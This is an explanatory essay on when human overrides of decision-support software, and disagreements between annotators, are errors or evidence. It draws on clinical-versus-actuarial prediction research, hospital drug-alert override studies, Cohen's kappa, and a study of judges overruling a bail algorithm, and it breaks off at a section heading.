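# When experts disagree with the algorithm or with each other: overrides and conflicting labels as error or evidence

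## What an override or a disagreement can mean

A decision-support system is software that recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. An override is a decision that differs from the software's recommendation. Disagreement also arises earlier, when people label the data used to train a program. For example, a program that finds disease in scans has to learn from many labeled scans, and annotators (people who label data, whether or not they are experts) often give the same scan different labels. Whoever runs the system or builds the dataset can treat the disagreement as a mistake and remove it, or treat it as information and keep it.

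Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The prescribing software warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding, but the doctor dismisses the warning and the prescription goes through. Doctors dismiss a large share of the drug warnings they see, so a hospital's logs will contain many such overrides and little to explain them.

Two eye specialists grade the same photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, and one enters "no disease" while the other enters "mild disease". Such disagreements happen regularly with these images. No recommendation is involved, the two grades have equal standing, and there may be no test that shows which is right.

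### Where the disagreement comes from

The doctor may know something that the software lacks. For example, the patient may have taken the same two drugs together last winter, under another hospital's care, without harm, and the record doesn't show it. This is private information, and a receptionist who heard the story would have it too, because having it takes no special skill.

She may also have the same facts as the software and judge them differently, for instance because she thinks a three-day course is too short to matter. Or she may accept the software's estimate of the risk and go ahead because the infection frightens her more. That disagreement is about values, about how bad each outcome would be, and no amount of data on bleeding will settle it. She may also think the warning is entirely correct and override it for a purely practical reason, because the safer antibiotic is out of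 stock, or because it needs a drip and the patient is going home today.

Two less flattering explanations remain. She may lack skill, in that she doesn't know how strongly this antibiotic acts on warfarin. Or the warning may have been the fortieth of a long shift, and she would have read it on a quieter morning. That kind of variation is called noise because it is unrelated to the facts of the case.

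Most of this also applies to the eye specialists. They have less private information, since both look at the same picture, though one may have seen last year's. More depends on judgment, because a faint red dot may be a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, an early sign of disease, or a speck on the lens. A specialist who dreads sending a sick patient home will label more of the doubtful dots as disease. Two specialists can also disagree because one of them pressed the wrong key.

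*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on language data, sorts the causes of conflicting labels into two groups. An annotation error is a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors. Label variation occurs when there is a valid reason for each of the different labels, because the item is ambiguous or the question is partly a matter of opinion. Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can eliminate label variation or should try to, though they concede that it is hard to distinguish from error in practice.

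The line is harder to apply in medicine. Whether a joke is funny has no answer beyond what people make of it. A patient either has a damaged blood vessel or hasn't, and a specialist can have an excellent reason for a label that turns out to be false. (Where "none" stops and "mild" begins is another matter, since doctors drew that boundary themselves.)

All these causes leave the same record, a click or a grade, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards. Some systems have a box for the reason, but a busy doctor can type anything into it.

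### The broken leg

The best-known example of a justified override comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly argues for formulas. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. A table of past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday, but it doesn't include the fact that he has a broken leg this week. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly put the chance near zero.

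Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things but doubted that this made them better forecasters overall, and the studies he collected supported him. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews that evidence. In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, giving one point for each favourable factor. He then compared his forecasts for 1,000 men with those of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men his score marked as likely to break parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. Of the men his score marked as safe, 86% kept parole, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score had to produce a forecast for everyone.

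Later reviews also found that formulas beat clinicians more often than the reverse. In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues compared the two on 136 predictions. The formula won by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the clinician won by a similar margin in fewer than 6%, and the rest were near ties. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions found that 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician.

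Recht thinks that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee this result. Meehl gave the clinician and the formula the same data, asked questions with only a few possible answers, and judged both by their average score over many people. Sort those people into groups with identical data. Nobody who has only that data can tell the members of a group apart, so one forecast has to serve for all of them. Suppose a share *q* of the group has the outcome in question, and the penalty for a forecast *p* is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it doesn't). The average penalty is then

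*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best possible forecast is simply the rate in the group. A clinician can match it and can't beat it.

This proof doesn't cover the broken leg, because the leg is a fact that the formula doesn't have. The proof also assumes that the rate *q* is known, while a real formula has only the rate from past cases, and populations change. Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. A doctor who overrides an old score because her patients no longer resemble the ones it was based on may well be right, even if she has no private information about them.

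When a clinician insists that a case is different, Meehl's answer was to count how often the clinician is right on all the occasions when he feels that way. If he still predicts less accurately than the actuarial table on those occasions, Meehl argued, he should be ignored. This is why the book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word".

In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the few studies that had done something like this, by showing clinicians the formula's conclusion and leaving them free to depart from it. The clinicians would have done better to follow the formula every time, because they made too many exceptions and most of them were wrong.

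Suppose the professor goes to the movies on 90 Fridays out of 100, and an injury explains five of the ten he misses. A forecaster who always predicts a visit is right 90 times. One who hears about the injuries and predicts accordingly is right 95 times. But if that forecaster also predicts an absence because of a cough, rain or a tired look on 15 Fridays when the professor does go, the total drops to 80, even though all five predictions based on injuries were correct.

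One could reply that five real exceptions are worth having, and that experts should just be more selective about when they override. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might gain an advantage, though nobody had properly tested this. There is also some evidence that experts notice things a model misses. In *Reply*, a letter to the *World Journal of Surgery*, Woodfield and Van Rij (2008) describe a study in which surgeons estimated the risk of an operation. The surgeon's estimate predicted major complications no better than other single risk factors did. But when the researchers added it to an established model with several factors, the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients better and fit the data more closely.

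The surgeons' knowledge went into the model as one more input, weighted according to how useful it was. An override instead replaces the model's answer with the person's. The same knowledge could easily help as an input but do harm as the basis for an override.

### A thousand cases

A simple example shows the count that Meehl asked for. An algorithm answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, an accuracy of 80%. A person reviews the answers and overrides 100 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong, so the final accuracy depends on how many of the 100 were wrong.

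| Wrong recommendations among the 100 overridden | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 82% |

A person who overrode 100 recommendations at random would catch 20 wrong ones, since one in five of all the recommendations is wrong. Those overrides would lower accuracy by six percentage points. If 60 of the 100 were wrong, the overrides would raise accuracy by two points.

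Suppose a person overrides *k* recommendations, of which *w* were wrong. The person corrects *w* errors and introduces *k* − *w*, so the number of right answers changes by *w* − (*k* − *w*), or 2*w* − *k*. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. The clinicians that Dawes, Faust and Meehl discuss did not meet this standard.

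In the row with 40, the recommendations this person objected to have a 40% chance of being wrong, twice the 20% chance across the whole caseload. These overrides are informative, meaning that they make it more likely that the recommendation was wrong, whether or not the person's own choice was better. Acting on them still lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%, because 60% of them replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. With these numbers, if a reviewer's objections find errors more than 20% but less than 50% of the time, they are informative, but acting on them lowers accuracy.

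As an algorithm gets better, there is a wider range in which a reviewer's objections are evidence of error but don't justify reversing its recommendations. Suppose the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the reviewer objects. An error is then eight times as likely as usual, but the recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the reviewer should leave it alone if the only alternative is to reverse it.

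There are usually other options. In the 40-wrong case, those 100 cases are a tenth of the caseload but contain a fifth of the algorithm's errors, so it makes sense to have a second reviewer check them or to look there for a fault in the software. Institutions other than hospitals already make use of objections that don't change the decision. Xu and colleagues point to courts, where the majority issues one binding ruling and the dissenting judges record their reasons for use in later cases.

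All of this changes once the two errors have different costs. Write *a* for the cost of overriding a correct recommendation and *b* for the cost of following a wrong one. If a share *p* of the overridden recommendations was wrong, overriding pays when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a mistaken override and a mistaken recommendation are equally harmful, overrides reduce harm overall only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Now suppose the software advises against a head scan and the doctor orders one anyway. If the software was right, the patient has an unnecessary scan, which counts as 1 unit of harm. If it was wrong, the override prevents a missed bleed, which counts as, say, 9. The threshold then falls from one-half to one in ten. If 40 of 100 such recommendations were wrong, overriding all of them prevents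 360 units of harm and causes 60, even though the doctor was wrong more often than the software.

With the drug warning, wrongly overriding may instead be the more harmful mistake. Overriding a correct warning risks a bleed, with a harm score of 9, while obeying a mistaken one means a slightly worse antibiotic, with a score of 1. With these scores, dismissing warnings does more good than harm only if more than nine in ten of those dismissed are wrong. Even the doctor for whom 60 of 100 dismissed warnings were wrong does more harm than good.

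Overrides can come out ahead even if the doctors show no special judgment. If one in five of the software's "no scan" recommendations is wrong and the threshold is one in ten, even random overrides come out ahead. In that case, the software's cut-off is in the wrong place given the consequences of each kind of error, and moving it would help more than overriding individual recommendations. When a question has more than two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose, so the count has to compare the cases where only the doctor was right with those where only the software was right.

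### Measuring agreement between graders

The two eye specialists have no recommendation to override, and often nobody knows the true answer, so researchers measure how much the graders agree. The percentage of scans they agree on is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because they would often agree by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 80% of the scans and each calls 80% of the scans healthy. If each had assigned grades at random in those proportions, they would both have said "healthy" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the scans and both "diseased" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68% by chance.

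Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so these graders are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The figure is so low because they often disagree about which scans show disease. Out of 100 scans, both graders call the same 70 healthy and the same 10 diseased, and they split on the other 20. The second grader agrees on only 10 of the 20 scans that the first calls diseased.

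Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the graders. If each grader had called half the scans healthy, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Comparing kappas from two clinics with very different patients is therefore risky.

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the graders are right. If each scan has one true answer out of two, one grader is wrong every time they split, so 20 splits mean at least 20 wrong grades. Their agreement on the other 80 scans doesn't show whether those grades are right, because two people can make the same mistake. For example, two specialists who both learned to overlook a faint early sign will agree with each other and miss every patient who has it. Graders can also share a mistake because they had the same teacher, work from the same outdated guideline, or face an image too blurred to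 show what is there.

### Missing outcomes, deference and distrust

The thousand-case table assumed that somebody later finds out which recommendations were wrong, but often nobody can. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 1,000 defendants, and a judge jails 100 of them until trial. Of the 900 who go free, 740 turn up in court. Nobody can observe whether the 100 who were jailed would have turned up, and those are the only cases on which the judge and the algorithm disagreed. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are observed only for cases in which a person made a particular decision. Here, the judge could have been right in anywhere from 740 to 840 cases, and so could the algorithm, so nobody can tell from the outcomes alone which was right more often. This is a central difficulty in studies of bail. Hospitals face a similar problem, since a doctor who heeds a warning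 and changes the drug never learns whether the first one would have done any harm.

Cases without an override are also hard to interpret. Adherence means following a recommendation, whether or not the person trusts it or agrees with it. A doctor may adhere because she checked the recommendation and agrees, or because overriding it takes longer than accepting it. Automation bias is following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A hospital where automation bias is common will log few overrides, so the low number isn't evidence that the recommendations are good.

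The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey link it to beliefs about exceptions. People in their earlier research thought algorithms were better at weighing facts consistently and humans were better at learning from mistakes and detecting exceptions to the rule, so they expected broken-leg cases before seeing one.

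Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people disliked algorithms because they had no way to intervene, and tested this on 288 participants in a university laboratory. Each participant used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to forecast how the student had ranked on a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model, and they knew that its forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unaltered or not at all, 32% chose to use the model. This rose to 76% when they could shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 outright. The groups that could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more people in them relied on the model.

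These participants knew nothing about the students beyond the nine facts the model also had. Yet those who chose to use the model and were allowed to change up to ten of its forecasts changed eight or nine on average.

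## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription on a hospital computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and recent laboratory results, and shows an alert if the combination matches one of its rules. In the Boston clinics that Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, about 5,000 rules covered pairs of drugs that interact, at three levels of danger. For a life-threatening pair, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. For a pair likely to cause serious injury, a window interrupted the order, and the doctor could cancel the prescription or override the alert. Milder interactions produced a notice that didn't interrupt the order.

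A doctor who overrode the middle kind of alert had to pick a reason from a short menu: she would monitor the patient, she would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, or there was no reasonable alternative. She could also pick "other", which had a box for free text. The system stored her choice with the date, the two drugs and her name.

Other hospitals record less about why doctors override alerts. In the Seoul emergency department that Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) describe in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, the alert is a line of text beside the order. Doctors can carry on without responding, so the log contains no reasons. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, compared the menus of override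 reasons at ten American sites and found that they offered between 3 and 100 options. Two sites required a reason. At the other eight, doctors gave one for 8% to 82% of their overrides, depending on the site.

### What an override rate measures

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention and dismiss important ones too.

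Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in two Riyadh hospitals over two and a half years. Inpatient orders set off more than three alerts per drug. Four-fifths of all alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several of these by prescribing tablets of different strengths to make up a 9 mg dose of warfarin. Doctors overrode 95.2% of all alerts.

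A rate like that fits careful doctors with poor alerts as well as careless doctors with good ones. It also depends on what counts as an override. The Seoul log treated an alert as heeded when the doctor removed the order, but many doctors then entered the same order again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override and got a rate of 92.9%, whereas their earlier study, which relied on the log, had reported 61.9%. (The hospital had changed its supplier of rules in the meantime, and the new sample favoured alerts that doctors often overrode, so the re-entered orders explain only part of the gap.)

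Doctors can also dismiss an alert and still take its advice. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. But in a randomized trial, the alert lowered patients' blood pressure, and doctors who saw it ordered the recommended care for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors who didn't. The most common reason for overriding was a plan to measure the blood pressure again. Many doctors seem to have read the advice, closed the window and acted on it later. This alert recommended a treatment rather than warning of a danger, so drug warnings may work differently.

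### Judging whether overrides were appropriate

To find out whether overrides were appropriate, researchers read the patients' records for a sample of them and judge each decision. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), which examined alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. The table compares it with three other reviews.

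| Study | Alerts | Sample | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | Serious drug interactions, Boston clinics | Eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates | 338 of 496 (68%) |
| Cho and colleagues | Kidney alerts, the same clinics | About two-thirds from the 25 heaviest overriders | 85 of 289 (29%) |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | Ten types of alert, two Riyadh hospitals | Similar numbers from each of the main types | 244 of 307 (79%) |
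| Park and colleagues | Dose, age and kidney alerts, Seoul emergency department | Twenty alerts that doctors often overrode | 340 of 355 (96%) |

The first two studies cover the same clinics, software and three years, yet one figure is more than twice the other. Part of the difference comes from how they judged whether an override was appropriate. Slight and colleagues looked mainly at the pair of drugs. They counted an override as inappropriate if the combination carried a serious risk, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, and 158 of the 496 overrides met that description. The reviewers then read the charts for the other 338 to see whether the doctors had followed through on their stated reasons. In 121 cases the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, and in 43 of those the doctor ordered the test in time. Across all the stated reasons, doctors followed through in 214 cases. If only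 those 214 count as appropriate, the rate of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

Cho and colleagues judged overrides against the patient's record. They looked at six months of kidney tests, searched the notes for evidence of the doctor's stated reason, and checked whether the doctor had tried a substitute or a lower dose. Most of the overrides they judged appropriate involved a patient whose kidney function had dipped briefly or was close to the cut-off, where a fixed rule is likely to be wrong. Doctors' most common logged reason by far was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the reviewers found only 32% of those overrides appropriate. Past tolerance is weak evidence of safety if the patient's kidneys have been getting worse. If "appropriate" means that the alert was wrong for that patient, 32% is well below the one-half needed when both kinds of error do equal harm.

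The kidney study also shows that a doctor's override rate is a poor measure of the doctor's judgment. The 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95% of their kidney alerts, while the comparison group dismissed 79%. Reviewers found 28% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 32% of the second group's. A hospital that used override rates to identify careless prescribers would have picked doctors whose override decisions were hardly worse than their colleagues'.

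The share of overrides that are appropriate also varies by type of alert. In the review by Poly and colleagues, it ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, 27% to 88% for kidney alerts, and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. They suggest that hospitals revise allergy and duplicate-drug alerts first, since doctors dismiss so many of them for good reason. The Riyadh reviewers would probably want to check before doing that, because they accepted 23 of 37 overrides of the ordinary allergy alert and only 16 of 37 for a second type labelled "new drug allergy".

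Judgments of the alerts themselves vary even more. In Seoul, the reviewers considered 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, which meant that the alert suited the patient's condition and helped. In Riyadh, 80% of the sampled alerts passed review, because an alert only had to have fired according to its own rule. The sampling also skews the results. Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode and left out drug interactions, so 7.3% isn't an estimate for all the alerts in that department. Egg-allergy alerts made up 40 of the alerts reviewed in Riyadh (13% of the sample) but only 226 of the 4.4 million in the log.

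Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but a doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have been right 92.7% of the time, because 354 of them were irrelevant. The doctors overrode 340 of the irrelevant alerts, but also 15 of the 28 relevant ones, or more than half. Their overrides were still informative, since 96% of the alerts they overrode were irrelevant, compared with about half of the 27 they did not override. These findings rest on small numbers and on reviewers who often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 for the relevance of the alert and 0.28 for the doctor's response. The Boston kidney team reached 0.93 after revising their criteria on practice cases until they agreed more than 90% of the time.

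### Harm to patients

An inappropriate override doesn't necessarily injure anyone. Slight and colleagues sorted their 158 inappropriate overrides by type of risk, including 45 with a risk of low blood pressure, 34 with a risk of serotonin syndrome (a toxic excess of the chemical serotonin) and 26 with a risk to the heart. They did not track injuries. Only 5 of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues measured adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug). The review lists all five as finding more of these events with inappropriate overrides.

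The size of that increase is harder to establish, and nobody can yet use a hospital's override rate to calculate how many patients are injured. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite an intensive care study in which inappropriate overrides were associated with six times the risk of adverse drug events. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues cite other research showing that such events are rare even after doctors override the highest-level alerts. Both findings could be true, because six times a very small risk is still small. Patients in intensive care are also unusually fragile, and inappropriate overrides may be more common among the sickest of them.

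### The quality of the record

Doctors mostly don't record their reasons for overriding alerts accurately. If they did, hospitals could sort good overrides from bad without reading charts. In Riyadh, the entry for 37.7% of the 4.2 million overrides was "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.3% it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own entry in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

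The menus are part of the problem. Seven of the ten American sites offered reasons that cannot apply to a drug interaction, such as that the patient isn't pregnant, usually because they used one list for every kind of alert. Doctors chose these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times in a year. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues suspect that many people faced with a long list pick the first item or a random one to get on with the prescription. Hospitals also ask for reasons partly so that they can prove in a lawsuit that the doctor knew the risk, and almost any entry serves that purpose.

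A doctor who doesn't record a reason for an override may still have had one. In 80 of the Boston overrides of drug-interaction alerts, the doctor chose "other" and left the box empty. The reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them, and in 47 cases the patient had been on both drugs before.

### Overrides as a fault detector

Alerts often malfunction. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, trace many of the faults to software upgrades, changes in the codes that records use, and mistakes in building the rules. If a hospital gave a blood test a new code but an alert still searched for the old one, the alert would keep prompting doctors to order a test that the patient had already had, and the doctors would override it.

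Some clinicians who override alerts complain in the comment box. According to the Healthcare IT News article *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, researchers at the Boston hospital group Partners HealthCare gathered 68 malfunctions from American institutions. Staff had reported most of them through help desks and similar channels. A student at Partners found five by chance while reading override comments.

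Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) turned this accident into a method in *Cranky comments*. They took every rule in their database with at least ten override comments, read a sample of the comments for each, and classified the rule as broken, not broken but improvable, or not broken. They then tested three automatic ways to move the broken rules to the top of a list:

- ranking rules by how many comments they attracted
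- searching the comments for words from a list of "cranky" vocabulary
- using a naïve Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from examples which words tend to go with a broken rule

The team found far more malfunctions through the comments than it had expected, and it considers the total a lower bound. It recommends the word list to hospitals that lack the resources for a more elaborate method. The team also relied on the comments to decide which rules were broken, which weakens the test. The test therefore measured how well a program can imitate a person reading complaints, and a rule that irritates everyone could look broken even if it works as its designers intended.

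The comments that Samal and colleagues collected on their blood-pressure alert are examples of what such a search can find. "Does not have CKD" suggests that the software had wrongly identified a patient as having chronic kidney disease. "Not PCP" means that the alert had reached someone other than the patient's primary care physician. Another doctor demanded, in capitals, the removal of an alert that blocked the start of a visit, and the researchers came to agree that showing the alert when the doctor opened the chart was a major design flaw. Such comments are useful even when the override was wrong, because a doctor who should have prescribed the drug can still be right that the alert came too early.

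Hospitals can also look for faults without any comments. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe how the Mayo Clinic did so in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. The researchers examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff, excluding those about drug interactions and drug allergies. They listed every time in six months that someone had dismissed an alert without acting, ranked the alerts by number of dismissals, looked for sudden changes in how often each one fired, and broke the figures down by hospital, department and job. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Eight of these were steady and three were rising sharply.

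A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff then discussed why each alert existed and why people overrode it. The most problematic alert reminded doctors to verify which medicines a new patient took at home. Staff took no action on 99% of its roughly 300,000 appearances. The panel explained that it fired when doctors opened the medication list before the pharmacists had done their part.

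Nobody on the panel knew much about one of the three rising alerts, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. A technical group checked it and found no error in its logic. A second group, which included clinicians from the hospital with the most overrides, worked out why overrides had jumped. Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about the same time. The alert had originally served infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses as well, and they felt that this kind of surveillance wasn't their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it only to the administrators, without interrupting them, but gave no figures on whether this worked.

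The override count showed where to look, but finding out what was wrong required talking to people. The count also wouldn't have shown which alerts to delete, since around half of the interruptions had to do with regulations or compliance.

Overrides and complaints can't reveal an alert that has stopped firing, because doctors never see the warning. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, report that these failures are particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions in general often last a long time.

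### Switching alerts off

If doctors dismiss nearly every alert of some kind, the hospital could stop showing it. Masud and colleagues looked for a safe way to do this with allergy alerts. Their hospital in Alabama produced 101,492 of them in 2023, about 11 for each patient affected, and doctors overrode 98.9%. Fewer than a tenth concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

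Masud and colleagues propose that the software use this history to record explicitly that the patient tolerates the drug, and then suppress the alert. They estimate that this could remove between 52% and 70% of the allergy alerts. A more cautious version would keep the alert and add the history to it, or replace it with a notice that doesn't interrupt. So far they have only analysed old records, without suppressing any live alerts. They assumed that a patient who had received a drug had tolerated it, without checking for reactions afterwards. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who took them safely before.

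The overrides themselves add almost nothing to the case. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no sign of that. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. These rates should differ more if doctors had been weighing each patient's history, and Masud and colleagues acknowledge that overriding may have become automatic. The drug history is itself partly a product of that habit, because when doctors dismiss nearly every allergy alert, patients keep receiving the drug whether or not anyone has considered the allergy.

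This is a serious problem for another approach, which trains a machine-learning program on past responses to filter out the alerts that doctors are likely to dismiss. Masud and colleagues warn that such a program may perpetuate poor decisions. In their Alabama data, a program that predicted "override" for every allergy alert would be right 98.9% of the time, but if the hospital let it suppress alerts on that basis, it would remove every warning about anaphylaxis. In the Boston kidney study, a program that learned to imitate the 289 overrides would hide the alert in the 204 cases where the reviewers thought the doctor should have heeded it. Doctors can't heed a hidden alert, so later logs would contain nothing to correct the mistake. Any clinical AI system trained on doctors' overrides has the same problem.

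A program could learn from chart reviewers' verdicts instead of from clicks. But the kidney and Riyadh teams each reviewed only about 300 overrides, and the Riyadh log contained more than four million.

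## Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail courts have no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, whereas reviewers can judge a dismissed drug warning by reading the patient's chart. To address this problem of selective labels, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated the missing outcomes using the way one court assigns cases to judges (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023).

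The study covered 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The algorithm calculated the scores by adding points for facts such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on probation. It recommended jail for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

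Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, a missing phone number, or an officer's note that the defendant might threaten a witness.

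The law in this city gives bail judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Counting right and wrong overrides, as in the thousand-case table, would be misleading here even if we knew every outcome, because most defendants stay out of trouble, including most of those with high scores. The study's figures imply that roughly three in ten defendants whom judges released against a detention recommendation went on to commit misconduct, so a simple count would treat about seven in ten of those overrides as right. But a judge could get a similar result by releasing high-scoring defendants without looking at their files, so the count mostly measures how lenient she is.

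Comparing misconduct rates has the opposite problem, because a judge can get a low rate by releasing only the safest defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 defendants by risk, and two judges each decide which of them to release.

| Who decides | Released | Misconduct among those released | Rate |
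|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 90 | 12 | 13.3% |
| Judge A | 70 | 7 | 10.0% |
| Algorithm, releasing the 70 lowest scores | 70 | 5 | 7.1% |
| Judge B | 95 | 13 | 13.7% |
| Algorithm, releasing the 95 lowest scores | 95 | 15 | 15.8% |

Judge A's rate is lower than the algorithm's only because she releases fewer people. If the algorithm had also released 70 people, it would have chosen a safer group. Judge B's rate is slightly higher than the algorithm's because he releases more people than its designers wanted, but he chooses them better than the algorithm would.

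A third judge might accept the algorithm's ranking but think that only 70 people should go free. She would override 20 recommendations and release the same 70 people the algorithm would choose at that release rate. Her overrides would reflect different values, and the comparison would correctly show no difference in accuracy.

In symbols, the measure for a judge is

Δ = *M* − *A*(*r*),

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released, *r* is the share she released, and *A*(*r*) is the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had if it released that same share, starting from the lowest scores. A positive Δ means that her overrides made decisions less accurate.

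### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

Court records contain *M* but not *A*(*r*), because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed. The court runs around the clock and judges work in rotation, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge almost at random. Once the researchers adjust for the shift, each judge sees roughly the same mix of defendants.

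The researchers first take everyone with a score at or below some cut-off. If one judge released all her defendants in this group, their misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for the whole group, including people whom other judges jailed. If no judge released them all, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share she released, then draw a straight line through the points and extend it to 100% release. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release.

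They repeat this for a series of cut-offs corresponding to release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They join the results to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate in that range, then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

Some judges handled a few hundred cases or fewer, so luck strongly affects their individual results. Angelova and colleagues correct for this when they estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, but they don't claim to know exactly how each judge performed.

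Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could only consider two extremes, that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released or that every one would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### How the judges compared with the algorithm

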